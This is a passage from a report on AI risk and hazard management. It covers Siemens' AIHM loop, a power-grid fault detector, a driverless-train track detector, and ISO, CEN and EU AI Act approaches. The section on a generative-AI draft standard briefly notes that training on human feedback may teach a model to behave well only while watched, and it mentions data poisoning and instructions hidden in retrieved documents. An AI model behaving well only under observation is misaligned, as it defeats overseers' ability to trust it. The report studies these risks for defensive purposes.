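To use the hazard list, a team repeats a loop of identification, assessment and treatment at each of AIHM's five lifecycle stages during development. Schnitzer and colleagues modelled the loop on ISO 31000, which separates estimating a risk from deciding whether it is acceptable. They merged these two steps into assessment because they found that the steps overlap heavily in AI development. They kept the rest close to the standard so that companies could fit the loop into their existing risk management.

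### The loop

In the identification step, the team filters the list twice. It first selects hazards by stage number, so a team about to train its model starts with the nine hazards numbered 3. Then domain experts and data scientists remove the hazards that don't apply to their technique or setting. For example, a team that trains a robot by trial and error may have no data labels to check, and a tool that predicts when a pump will break raises fewer questions about discrimination than one that ranks job applicants. The team writes down its reason for keeping or dropping each hazard. Because eight hazards come up at more than one stage, a team that dropped nothing would make 40 assessments over the whole project.

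The team assesses each remaining hazard according to its mode. If the hazard has a metric, the team sets the acceptance criterion before measuring, because a team that has already seen its model score 87% will find it easy to believe that 85% is enough.

The team then treats the hazards that fail the assessment. For example, if small changes in the input cause a model to make errors, the developers can retrain it on extra examples made by altering existing ones, which is called data augmentation. If good examples are too difficult or expensive to make, they can use regularisation instead. They then assess the hazard again and repeat the process until the system meets every criterion or they conclude that it can't.

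A team can therefore finish the loop with a hazard still above its threshold. In that case, AIHM requires a warning to the developer and additional safeguards. Either way, the team keeps a record of what it did and why, so an auditor can follow its reasoning.

### A fault detector for power grids

Schnitzer and colleagues tried the loop on a system that detects high-impedance ground faults. In these faults, current leaks from a power line into the ground through a poor conductor, such as a tree or dry soil. The current is often too small to trip ordinary protective equipment, but it can start a wildfire, and even specialists find these faults hard to identify. The detector is a deep neural network that classifies measurements of voltage and current over time as "fault" or "no fault". When it finds a fault, it alerts a person, who decides what to do.

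Schnitzer and colleagues simulated the process instead of running it alongside development. They interviewed the project's lead data scientist and domain expert in three sessions totaling four hours. They report on four hazards from different stages.

They ruled out the first, discriminatory data bias, at the second filter because the training data contain only voltages and currents. This is reasonable but a little hasty. If most of the measurements came from city grids, the detector might miss more faults in the countryside, where people may also be more exposed to wildfires. Rural residents would then be less safe, even though the data contain nothing about people. Because the reason is written down, a reviewer can see what it leaves out and ask where the measurements came from.

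The second hazard was lack of robustness. Schnitzer and colleagues set deliberate attacks aside because creating manipulated measurements and getting them into the system would take extreme effort, but they were concerned about ordinary measurement noise. They planned for the data scientists and domain experts to simulate disturbed measurements and set the largest drop in performance they could tolerate. If the actual drop was larger, they would retrain the network on simulated data and measure the drop again.

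The third hazard was an inappropriate degree of transparency to users. Users can't see how the network reaches its output, and acting on an alarm could mean shutting down the grid. Because the users are experts, the chosen treatment was a dashboard that shows each reported fault with the measurements that led to it. Schnitzer and colleagues give no acceptance criterion for the dashboard and don't reassess the hazard after adding it. An operator who sees the measurements may still not know what set off the alarm, since even specialists struggle to recognise these faults. The dashboard also protects people only as long as someone looks at it. If the company later lets the detector cut the power by itself, the team will have to reassess this hazard along with the degree of automation.

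The last hazard was data drift. Temperature and humidity affect the measurements, so a detector trained in one region may do worse in another, and climate change could shift the measurements everywhere. The treatment was the retraining and regular data comparison described under lifecycle stage. Schnitzer and colleagues don't say how large a deviation should trigger action.

The case doesn't support their conclusion that the framework is effective in managing AI hazards, because they made no measurements before or after applying it. Even the retraining is hypothetical, since they assume that the drop in performance is too large and describe what the team would do next. They also don't compare the result with what the developers would have done without the framework, and a competent data scientist would probably have thought of measurement noise without a list. The case couldn't reveal a hazard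 missing from the list either, because they had drawn up the list around the same project.

The claim of effectiveness therefore rests on an illustration. The illustration is still useful because it shows that two of the loop's steps, dropping a hazard and choosing a test, lead to specific decisions that someone else can check. To find out whether AIHM improves a system, researchers could give the AIHM list to half of several teams, ask every team to list its hazards, and count how many of the faults found in later testing each team had foreseen.

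### How treating one hazard can worsen another

Retraining the detector on noisy data could make it less accurate on clean data. Schnitzer and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues on this trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Zhang and colleagues studied deliberately manipulated inputs, so the loss may be smaller for ordinary noise, but a team would have to measure accuracy on both clean and noisy data to find out.

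Suppose the detector must find at least 93% of the faults in clean measurements, and that noise may lower this rate by no more than 5 percentage points. The figures in the table are invented.

| Detector | Faults found in clean measurements | Faults found in noisy measurements | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| After retraining | 92% | 89% | 3 points |

Before retraining, the detector fails the criterion for noise. After retraining, it passes that criterion but fails the one for clean measurements. The team can look for another treatment, such as filtering out the noise before it reaches the network, or reconsider the criteria.

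To choose between the two versions, the team needs to know how often faults coincide with noise. Let *q* be the share of faults that occur while the measurements are noisy. The original detector finds

0.95 × (1 − *q*) + 0.80 × *q* = 0.95 − 0.15*q*

of all faults, and the retrained one finds 0.92 − 0.03*q*. The retrained detector is better if *q* is more than 25%. Storms may bring down power lines and disturb the measurements at the same time, so *q* could be high even if the measurements are clean on most days.

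The example also shows that a limit on the drop isn't enough by itself, because a detector that found only 60% of faults, with or without noise, would have no drop and so would meet the limit.

A treatment can also bring back a hazard from an earlier stage. Simulated noise is synthetic data, and if it doesn't resemble real noise, the network learns to cope with the wrong disturbances. AIHM lists unrealistic synthetic data only under stage 2, so a team that filters strictly by stage will miss this hazard when treating robustness in stage 3.

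Schnitzer and colleagues recommend analysing such trade-offs before choosing a treatment and checking them again afterwards, but they don't specify which other hazards to check. A cautious team would check every hazard that depends on the model or its data, which is a lot of work to repeat by hand after each round of training.

### From hazards to verifiable requirements

In their 2024 follow-up, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues use the hazard list to help build a safety assurance case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Engineers already write such cases for trains and cars. These cases are harder to write for AI because nobody can fully specify what a railway track looks like in all weather, and developers don't set a neural network's parameters directly. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference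 between what designers intend and what they manage to specify.

They propose to support the safety case by showing that known problems with AI, which they call AI safety concerns, are absent or under control. This term is narrower than AIHM's "hazard" because it covers only problems that can make a system less safe, not purely legal or economic ones.

A team first selects the concerns that apply to its system. It then breaks each concern down into goals for its application until they are specific enough for a metric to give meaningful evidence. "Lack of robustness" is too broad to measure, but a team can measure how well a train's camera system works in fog. A vehicle that never leaves a factory building doesn't need that test. Next, the team turns each goal into one or more verifiable requirements, which are statements that evidence can show to be true or false. Finally, it applies metrics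 and mitigation measures until every requirement is true.

The method takes its name from a table, the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns. Each row links a concern to a lifecycle stage, a verifiable requirement, and the metric or mitigation measure that provides the evidence. An engineer preparing the training data can filter the table for that stage and see what to do.

### The track detector

Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues demonstrate the method on a neural network from safe.trAIn, a German research project on a driverless regional train. The network finds the track in a camera image by giving each pixel the value 1 if it belongs to the track and 0 if it doesn't. The train needs this to work out whether an object is in its way.

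They measure the detector's performance by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels that are track in both the output and the label / pixels that are track in either

IoU is more informative than the share of correct pixels. If the track covers 5% of an image, a detector that finds no track gets 95% of the pixels right, but its IoU is zero.

They work through three concerns, which lead to eight goals and ten requirements.

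| Concern | Goal | Verifiable requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | A sound labelling process | Labelling follows quality guidelines; labellers pass a test on the guidelines |
| | Evidence that the labels are accurate enough | Inspectors review more than *x*% of the labels; wrong labels change performance by no more than a set amount |
| | Automatic detection of errors | People correct or remove every image that scores below a threshold for label accuracy |
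| Synthetic data | Similar performance on real and synthetic images | The difference in performance stays within a threshold |
| | Similar processing of real and synthetic images | The difference in the network's internal activity stays within a threshold |
| Lack of robustness | No need for protection against attacks | Experts approve a written argument |
| | Robustness in known conditions | Performance reaches a threshold in each condition |
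| | No unknown weaknesses | Performance reaches a threshold on examples from a search for new weaknesses |

The labelling guidelines have to define what counts as track. Otherwise, one labeller may mark only the rails while another marks the whole track bed, and the network would learn from contradictory examples. A second person should also review the labels independently.

To find out how much wrong labels matter, the developers train the same network twice, once on accurate labels (*F*<sub>acc</sub>) and once on labels that they have deliberately damaged (*F*<sub>inacc</sub>). They test both on separate images with accurate labels, *D*<sub>test</sub>, and require that

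difference = |PI(*F*<sub>acc</sub>, *D*<sub>test</sub>) − PI(*F*<sub>inacc</sub>, *D*<sub>test</sub>)| ≤ ε

where PI is a performance indicator, in this case the mean IoU, and ε is a threshold that the team sets in advance. The result applies to the network on the train only if the developers train that one in the same way. It also applies only to the kind of damage they tried. If they blur the edges of the labels at random, they learn nothing about what happens when every labeller leaves out the track bed. And they need the inspectors' figures to interpret the result, because a network that copes with 1% wrong labels may not cope with the 5% that the inspectors find.

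### A threshold with numbers

Real pictures of railway accidents are rare, so developers also train and test on synthetic images. They then need to know whether results on synthetic images carry over to real ones. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues compare the same network's performance on both:

difference = |PI(*D*<sub>real</sub>) − PI(*D*<sub>synth</sub>)| ≤ ε

The paper leaves the choice of ε to a team of AI, safety and domain experts, since no single value suits every application. Suppose the team chooses 0.03 and gets the following invented results.

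| Images | Mean IoU in clear weather | Mean IoU in rain | Share of images with rain | Overall mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.90 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.88 |
| Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 80% | 0.88 |

The overall difference is zero, so the detector meets the requirement. But in each kind of weather it scores 0.06 higher on the synthetic images, which is twice the threshold. The averages match only because the synthetic set contains more rain. An engineer who used the synthetic rain images to predict performance in real rain would expect a score of 0.86 and get 0.80.

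Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues warn about this problem. They ask for data sets that match in other respects, such as the proportion of each kind of weather, and that are large enough for the difference to be statistically significant. A team could also apply the threshold to each kind of weather separately.

Because the comparison depends so heavily on the choice of images, they add a second test that looks inside the network. The developers record how strongly the neurons in certain layers respond to real images and to synthetic ones, which gives two probability distributions, *P*<sub>real</sub> and *P*<sub>synth</sub>. They require that

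Δ(*P*<sub>real</sub>, *P*<sub>synth</sub>) ≤ ε′

where Δ measures the distance between the distributions. A large distance suggests that the network processes the two kinds of image differently, even if it happens to score equally well on both. It is harder to choose a sensible ε′ than a sensible ε, because no railway expert has any experience of how far apart these distributions can be before a train becomes less safe.

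### Robustness in fog, dust and darkness

As in the power-grid case, the team sets deliberate attacks aside. According to the project's risk analysis, it is extremely unlikely that someone would create manipulated images to take control of the train. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues add that researchers still disagree about whether defences against such images are worthwhile. The requirement is that experts in safety, AI and railways approve this argument. They would need to review it again if attacks became easier, but the requirement doesn't include a further review.

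For natural disturbances, the team starts from a description of where and when the train will operate. This leads to six kinds of condition: sensor noise, difficult lighting, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects, and geometric changes to the image. For each condition *i*, the developers prepare a set of test images *D*<sub>i</sub>, for example by changing the brightness and contrast of real ones. The requirement is

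PI(*D*<sub>i</sub>) ≥ *v*<sub>i</sub> for every *i*

where the team sets each threshold *v*<sub>i</sub> according to how likely and how dangerous the condition is. This is better than the limit on the drop in the power-grid case, since a detector that performs badly everywhere can't pass.

The requirement covers only the conditions on the list. A detector might cope with fog or a dirty lens alone but fail when they occur together, and six kinds of condition make 15 pairs. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues accept that the list may be incomplete, so they want developers to search for unknown conditions that lower performance and to set a further threshold for the examples they find.

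The three concerns also depend on one another. Most of the robustness tests use altered images, so their results are only as reliable as the evidence that altered images resemble real ones. That comparison relies on accurate labels. If a team finds a fault in the labels late in the project, it has to reconsider all the results that depend on them. A table with a separate row for each requirement doesn't show these dependencies.

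### What became of mode and level

Of AIHM's three axes, only stage has its own column in the new table. Mode is now a property of individual requirements. For inaccurate labels, the goal of a sound labelling process is qualitative, while the other two goals are quantitative. AIHM classifies the whole hazard as technical, so the new arrangement is more accurate and gives people less reason to overlook methods that belong to another mode.

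The socio-technical mode has no clear successor. A method that deals only with safety needs it less, but still needs it, because if a train's detector misses some groups of people more often than others, as the pedestrian detectors in the first section did, the unfairness is also a danger. Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß report that the project did implement a metric for bias and fairness, in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report on the project by its railway partner, Siemens Mobility.

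Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues recommend a column for the system component instead of level. This is more precise than AIHM's choice between system and application. On the train, the components include the track detector, several detectors for people, and the software that combines their results. Meller and colleagues describe how the system's designers sent a questionnaire to the people responsible for each component, asking how the component could fail and how it dealt with the safety concerns. Recording the component therefore helps identify specific people to ask, whereas AIHM's level only suggests what kind of person should act.

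The disadvantage is that some hazards don't belong to any component. A wrong degree of automation, for example, concerns the whole train, the staff and the passengers. The description of the operating conditions doesn't belong to a component either, and Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues leave it to a separate argument.

### From the detector to the whole train

As with AIHM's thresholds, a team can meet every requirement in the table without learning how likely the train is to hurt someone, which Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues acknowledge. A threshold for one component may even give false confidence, because its effect on the whole system is unclear. For example, a track mask that is slightly too narrow may do no harm on an empty line but could hide a person standing beside the rail.

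The project set a separate target for the train's whole obstacle detection system. Safety experts used event trees, which trace the possible consequences of a failure, to work out that the system may miss at most 1% of dangerous obstacles. This is also roughly the error rate that a 1993 study by Hinzen gives for human drivers. Meller and colleagues express the target as a probability of failure on demand (PFD):

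PFD = 1 − recall, where recall = obstacles found / (obstacles found + obstacles missed)

They chose this measure because a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, so a failure rate per hour would be a poor measure of the detector's performance. This rarity also makes the target hard to verify. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of finding all of *n* obstacles would be 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a team needs this chance to be no more than 5%, which takes 299 tests without a miss. One miss would raise the number to 473. At one obstacle a year, a single train would need about three centuries to meet 299 obstacles. The project therefore relied on a virtual test field, with synthetic images and recordings of dummies on a railway site in Berlin, which makes it even more important that the synthetic images are realistic.

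No single detector has to reach a 1% miss rate by itself. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system, which measures distances with laser light, each miss 10% of obstacles. If the train brakes whenever either system detects an obstacle, and their errors are independent, it misses only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If fog blinds both systems in 5% of cases, the train misses at least 5%. The designers therefore combined different sensors, and AI with conventional methods, hoping they would fail at different times.

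Braking whenever either system reports an obstacle also produces more false alarms. Recall doesn't measure these, so a system that always reported an obstacle would have perfect recall. Braking only when both systems report an obstacle would reduce false alarms, but the train would miss 19% of obstacles if the systems' errors were independent. The designers combined the two rules to balance safety and punctuality.

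The safety concerns are only one part of the project's safety argument, which has five pillars. Meller and colleagues place them under the development process. The other four pillars are the mix of different detectors, an understanding of why the system decides as it does, testing, and monitoring in operation. The engineers also carried out failure mode and effects analyses of four components, including the track detector, and of the whole system.

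### What the train project achieved

The project ran from January 2022 to March 2025, three months longer than planned, partly because test data arrived late. The partners identified 22 safety concerns and implemented 20 metrics, each with a fact sheet on its limitations.

They also automated much of the reassessment that AIHM leaves to people. Whenever a developer changes the model or the data, software reruns the tests and updates the affected parts of the safety argument. If retraining the track detector for fog made it worse in sunlight, the next test results would show it, provided someone had written a requirement for sunlight. The partners tried automatic reports with thresholds on two components, the track detector and one stage of the software that combines sensor data.

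Three German technical inspection organisations, TÜV Nord, TÜV Süd and TÜV Rheinland, were partners in the project and reviewed the concept for the safety case. They found the approach plausible and easy to follow, but had reservations because the system was only a prototype. This is more scrutiny than the power-grid case received, although it came from inside the project. Meller and colleagues publish no detection rates, so readers cannot tell whether the prototype came close to missing only 1% of obstacles. They aimed only to show how the argument for safety would work, not to produce a complete safety case.

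Siemens Mobility still uses the labelling process that it developed with its parent company, Siemens AG, to deal with inaccurate labels. Sonja Zillner, who worked on both AIHM and the Landscape, presents another approach to developing AI products in the abstract of a talk in ESWC's *Keynotes Announcement* (2025). Siemens was then introducing this approach, the Siemens Generative Risk Management Process, to help developers deal with complicated legal requirements and a growing range of risk sources. Its introduction shows that a large company finds such a process worth having, but doesn't show whether the resulting products are safer.

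There are still considerable barriers to using AI on the railway. The European railway software standard, EN 50716, recommends against it. Siemens Mobility is also a partner in AutomatedTrain, a project on driverless journeys between stations and the places where trains are parked. Its engineers adopted safe.trAIn's method for describing operating conditions, but their obstacle detection uses no AI.

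## How standards and the EU AI Act sort AI hazards

The teams behind the power-grid detector and the driverless train could use a hazard list that Siemens researchers had written, but most developers start from a standard or a law. These documents sort AI hazards differently from AIHM, partly because they differ on whom risk management should protect.

### Seven kinds of risk source

The main international guidance on AI risk is the standard ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023. It keeps the structure of ISO 31000, the general risk management standard that AIHM also follows, and adds advice where AI requires it. It adds nothing to three of the eight principles in ISO 31000.

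An annex to ISO/IEC 23894:2023 describes common sources of AI risk. An overview of the standard by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists seven kinds. The table sorts AIHM's 24 hazards into these kinds, based on the names.

| Kind of risk source | AIHM hazards that fit best |
|---|---|
| Complexity of the environment | Inadequate description of the operating conditions |
| Lack of transparency and explainability | Wrong degree of transparency to users; lack of explainability |
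| Level of automation | Wrong degree of automation |
| Machine learning | 17 hazards, from untrustworthy data sources to concept drift |
| System hardware | Missing hardware requirements |
| System lifecycle | Inadequate planning of performance requirements; insufficient documentation |
| Technology readiness | None |

Seventeen hazards fall under machine learning, so a developer learns about as little from that label as from AIHM's system level. The kinds also overlap because they are defined in different ways. Hardware is a place where faults occur, technology readiness is the maturity of a technique, and lifecycle problems are lapses in how people develop and run a system. If a contractor mislabels photographs of brake discs, the error belongs under machine learning and arguably under the lifecycle too.

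ISO/IEC 23894, unlike AIHM, treats lifecycle problems as just one of seven kinds of risk source. A manager who lists wrong training labels under machine learning, another of the seven, therefore does not record when to look for them. An annex partly fills this gap with an example that maps the risk management process onto the lifecycle in ISO/IEC 22989. But the example matches lifecycle stages to steps of the process, such as assessment and treatment, not to individual risk sources, so the manager still has to work out that labels need checking before training starts.

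Deussen, who edited ISO/IEC 23894, explains in *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* (2022) that the standard contains guidance but no requirements, so it can't serve as a basis for certification. It addresses risks to the organisation that uses it, and treats effects on individuals, society and the environment as part of those risks.

This affects what counts as dealing with a risk. The treatments Deussen lists include buying insurance and even increasing a risk to pursue an opportunity. Under this approach, the employer from the first section, whose language model writes biased summaries of job applications, could legitimately treat the risk by insuring against lawsuits, though this would not help the applicants.

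ISO/IEC 23894's wider view of the organisation also has advantages. The standard recommends an inventory of everywhere an organisation develops or uses AI, which might catch cases like the tablet keyboard that brought AI into patient records unnoticed. It also mentions that staff may lose expertise as AI supports more of their decisions, a problem missing from AIHM's list. It advises passing lessons from a project up to the people who run programmes and set strategy, whereas AIHM's loop stays within one project.

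In *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, Leone de Castris compares this organisational approach with the product safety approach, in which risk means possible harm to people. She draws on four frameworks, including ISO/IEC 23894, to build a taxonomy that distinguishes risk sources from hazards. Poor data quality, for example, is a risk source, and the discriminatory output it leads to is a hazard. Most of AIHM's hazards would be risk sources in this taxonomy. The taxonomy also divides risk sources into a technical layer and an application layer, much like AIHM's levels. However, it puts hardware in the technical layer and human oversight, misuse and social context in the application layer.

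### Functional safety and the use of AI

Engineers who build emergency stops and similar protective functions work under stricter rules. Their field, functional safety, covers the part of safety that depends on these functions working correctly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, notes that the field's established standards don't deal with AI and that some forbid it.

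TR 5469 discusses six groups of risk factors: automation and control, transparency and explainability, the environment, malicious inputs, hardware, and the maturity of the technology. All except malicious inputs match kinds of risk source in ISO/IEC 23894.

The report's scheme sorts uses of AI instead of hazards. One axis is the usage level, which depends on what the AI does for the safety function. The table uses invented examples of a robot arm that must stop when a person comes near.

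| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make automated decisions | A neural network detects a person and stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make automated decisions | A network tells technicians that a sensor is wearing out |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | An AI tool writes the rule that decides when to stop |
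| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | A network plans the arm's movements, which changes how often it has to stop |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A network on a separate computer counts parcels |

The other axis is the technology class, which depends on how far the AI can satisfy the properties a safety function needs. Engineers assign Class I if they can develop and review the technology under existing functional safety standards. A short decision rule that an engineer can read line by line might qualify, but a deep neural network usually wouldn't, because nobody wrote down its behaviour in advance. For such technology, TR 5469 proposes choosing the desired properties and deriving acceptance criteria for each of three stages in building and running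 the system.

Usage level roughly indicates how directly a fault can lead to injury, which AIHM's three axes do not. AIHM classifies lack of robustness as a technical system hazard whether the network stops the robot arm or counts parcels. TR 5469 puts the network that stops the arm at level A1 and the one that counts parcels at level D, so an engineer can see which deserves more work.

The level can also change while the software stays the same. The power-grid detector only alerts a person, so if the company treats it as part of the grid's protection, it would probably be at level A2. If the company later lets it cut the power by itself, it moves to A1. AIHM would then prompt the team to reconsider the degree of automation, but TR 5469 also links the change to the evidence they need.

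TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs developers but does not bind them. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is now turning it into a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards body. Part 2 will contain guidance and part 3 examples. BSI, the British standards body, says the series will also consider how security threats can affect safety. Part 3 is the furthest along in the public record, and comments on ISO/IEC's committee draft of it closed on 11 April 2026.

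### Generative AI: who should address which source

Another ISO/IEC project, ISO/IEC TS 25568, *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, comes closer to AIHM because it sorts risk sources by lifecycle stage and names who should deal with them. On 30 October 2024, ISO/IEC opened the ballot on whether to start the project. By 8 May 2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, when national bodies review and comment on the text. ISO lists it as under development.

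An early ISO draft with no number or date has the same title and scope. It sets out 21 risk sources along the lifecycle in ISO/IEC 5338. The table condenses the draft's two main tables.

| Stage | Risk sources | Who should address them |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Objectives that conflict with law or ethics; unreasonable division of responsibility | Everyone involved |
| Design and development | Training data; learning algorithm; data annotation; training on human feedback | Data provider; developers of the original and the fine-tuned model |
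| Verification and validation | Test data; the way people carry out the tests | Developer, evaluator, auditor |
| Deployment | Insecure surroundings; unprotected model; vulnerable model | Provider, developer, system integrator |
| Operation: inputs | Users' inputs; other data that reach the model while it runs | Provider, data provider, customer |
| Operation: outputs | Generated content; malicious use; lack of transparency and explainability | Provider, regulators |
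| Continuous validation | Data poisoning | Data provider, provider |
| Re-evaluation | Insufficient evaluation of risks; inaccurate treatment | Developer, evaluator, auditor |
| Retirement | Incomplete disposal of data or of the model | Provider, developer, system integrator |

The draft also indicates how generative AI affects each source. Nine sources are the same as in conventional AI, ten take a new form or have a larger impact, and two are new. The new sources are the content that the system generates and training on human feedback, which may teach a model to behave well only while people are watching.

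Some of these entries fill gaps in AIHM. Retirement has its own row, so the hospital that left X-ray images on an old server would be reminded to delete them. Data poisoning appears under continuous validation, when AIHM's numbering would no longer cover it, although someone can also poison data before a model exists. The data that reach a running model include documents it retrieves, where an attacker can hide instructions (indirect prompt injection).

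The draft gives a good reason for naming stakeholders, which is that making people responsible for risks at stages where they have no control is inefficient. For example, the developer of a language model can do little about a malicious user it never deals with, while the company that runs the service can close the user's account. AIHM's level can't show this difference in control.

The assignments are coarse, though, because the draft gives one set of stakeholders to all the sources in a stage. A company that supplies photographs is therefore listed alongside training on human feedback, over which it may have no influence. The wording is also inconsistent. The heading refers to the stakeholders responsible for addressing risks, while the table's title refers to those "facing" them. The two groups can differ, since a patient faces the risk of a false medical record but can't address it.

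A more practical problem is that the draft names the hospital, as the customer, only under inputs, even though the hospital controls how doctors use the tool. The invented potassium result counts as generated content, for which the draft names the provider and regulators. The clauses on analysing and treating risks were still empty in this early draft, so a later version may give the hospital more to do.

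### The European draft standard

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing their own standards for the AI Act, and the one on risk management takes the product safety approach. *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, is for providers, meaning those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the market under their own name. It explicitly excludes risks to organisations themselves, so insurance against lawsuits, for example, would not count as reducing a risk to job applicants.

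The draft standard prEN 18228 keeps Guide 51's definition of a hazard but changes the definition of harm. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts only if it can lead to one of these. If a delivery robot dents an empty van, that is harm under Guide 51 but normally not under the draft.

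Interference doesn't require any further damage. Reading someone's private information without consent interferes with their right to privacy, even if nothing else happens and they never find out. So the draft covers a case that AIHM misses. The face-recognition system from the first section, which tracks dissidents without error, has a hazard under prEN 18228 because the tracking itself interferes with people's rights. The draft also covers the rejected job applicant's case better than AIHM does, since discrimination can count as harm without any injury.

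Including rights makes the usual risk calculation harder. A surveillance system, for example, interferes with privacy every time it works as planned, so the probability of interference is close to one and the decision depends almost entirely on how serious the interference is and whether the law permits it. The draft separates absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law lets people limit under certain conditions. An annex covers how to set acceptability criteria for interference with rights. Like AIHM, the draft requires these criteria but does not specify what level of risk is acceptable.

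CEN and CENELEC divide the lifecycle into pre-market and post-market stages at the point when a provider places the system on the market or puts it into service. Installation, maintenance and decommissioning are post-market. This boundary falls within AIHM's evaluation and deployment stage, so a company using AIHM would have to split that stage. The draft includes testing under real-world conditions, which may take place before release, and requires providers to collect and review information about the system and act on it.

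Separating the pre-market and post-market stages is useful because a provider can still decide not to sell a system before its release. After release, people may already be relying on the system, and the provider has to find out how it behaves in places the provider doesn't control. Two stages would be too few for a developer deciding when to check labels or look for overfitting, since both tasks are pre-market.

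An annex to the draft gives examples of hazards with related risk scenarios, hazardous situations and harms. The examples show how a hazard can harm people, which teams using AIHM have to work out for themselves. They are informative, so providers don't have to use them. The draft also requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which has no entry of its own in AIHM.

The draft entered the public enquiry stage on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months after the original due date. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition, was open for comments from 11 September to 11 November 2026. The listed publication date is 30 March 2027, and the definitions may change before then. Systems that conform to the standard will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act only if the EU cites the published standard in its Official Journal.

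### What the Act requires

The AI Act doesn't list hazards. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) set out to extract a list from the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Three of AIHM's four authors took part in the study.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these requirements to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as CV-screening tools, from 2 August 2026, and to high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Providers should check the amended text of the Act before relying on the original dates.

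Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues first divided the legal text of Articles 8 to 15 into single obligations. They started from the smallest numbered units and split any unit that contained more than one obligation. For example, Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems and states what the testing must ensure, which makes two obligations. This produced 111 candidates.

They then removed 24 of them in four steps:

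| Reason for removal | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Article 8 only repeats that providers must meet the other articles | 4 | 107 |
| "May" gives permission and imposes no duty | 7 | 100 |
| The statement concerns the Commission, assessment bodies or the Act itself | 6 | 94 |
| The statement only introduces the requirements that follow it | 7 | 87 |

Four raters sorted the remaining 87 requirements into three classes: requirements about an AI-specific risk source, such as unrepresentative training data; requirements for a process, such as a risk management system; and requirements for documentation, such as instructions that include the provider's contact details.

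| Article | AI-specific risk sources | Processes | Documentation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9: Risk management | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 10: Data | 11 | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| 11: Technical documentation | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 12: Record-keeping | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| 13: Information for deployers | 2 | 0 | 14 | 16 |
| 14: Human oversight | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| 15: Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
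| All | 27 (31%) | 40 (46%) | 20 (23%) | 87 |

The percentages count obligations without weighting them, so the 31% figure doesn't mean that only 31% of the Act is about risk. Article 13 produces 14 documentation requirements largely because it lists what the instructions for use must contain, while a single sentence in Article 15 can take a developer months to satisfy.

Article 9 is the clearest example, as all 18 of its requirements concern processes. One of these processes is identifying the system's known and foreseeable risks, which the Act leaves to the provider. A provider could use AIHM's list for this, but would have to add any of the system's risks that the list lacks.

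### How far the raters agreed

Each rater could give a requirement a second class, and rated their confidence in each class as low, medium or high. These ratings counted as 0.33, 0.66 and 1 vote. The requirement got the class with the most votes, and the raters discussed any ties. One rater with high confidence could therefore outvote three with low confidence, whose votes add up to 0.99. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

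Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, but for more than two raters. Four raters form six pairs. If three of them choose "process" and one chooses "documentation", three of the six pairs agree, so agreement on that requirement is 50%. The observed agreement is the average over all the requirements. The agreement expected by chance, *p*<sub>e</sub>, is the sum of the squares of each class's share of all ratings. Both figures go into the same formula as for Cohen's kappa.

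The four raters reached a kappa of 0.69 when choosing a main class. If they used the three classes about as often as the final result suggests, the chance agreement *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.31² + 0.46² + 0.23² = 0.36. A kappa of 0.69 then means that about 80% of the pairs agreed.

Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues also calculated kappa for each class separately, by comparing whether the raters had used that label at all.

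| Class | Fleiss' kappa, all four raters | Cohen's kappa, lowest and highest pair |
|---|---|---|
| AI-specific risk sources | 0.61 | 0.46 and 0.77 |
| Processes | 0.66 | 0.54 and 0.82 |
| Documentation | 0.73 | 0.58 and 0.78 |

By a common rule of thumb, agreement is "substantial" from 0.61, so the class that matters most for the study only just qualifies. This is understandable, since recognising a demand for a document is easier than deciding whether a sentence about oversight is really about AI. The raters had also practised on 21 of the 87 requirements, and the team revised the instructions until agreement on these was high enough. The final figures include those 21, so they may slightly overstate agreement.

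All four raters worked in AI engineering or research at the same institution. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues accept that agreement within such a group shows consistency but not that the classification is right. A lawyer might see a duty to inform where an engineer sees a technical risk. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues did measure agreement, though, which Schnitzer and colleagues didn't do for AIHM's stages, modes and levels.

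### Forty risk sources

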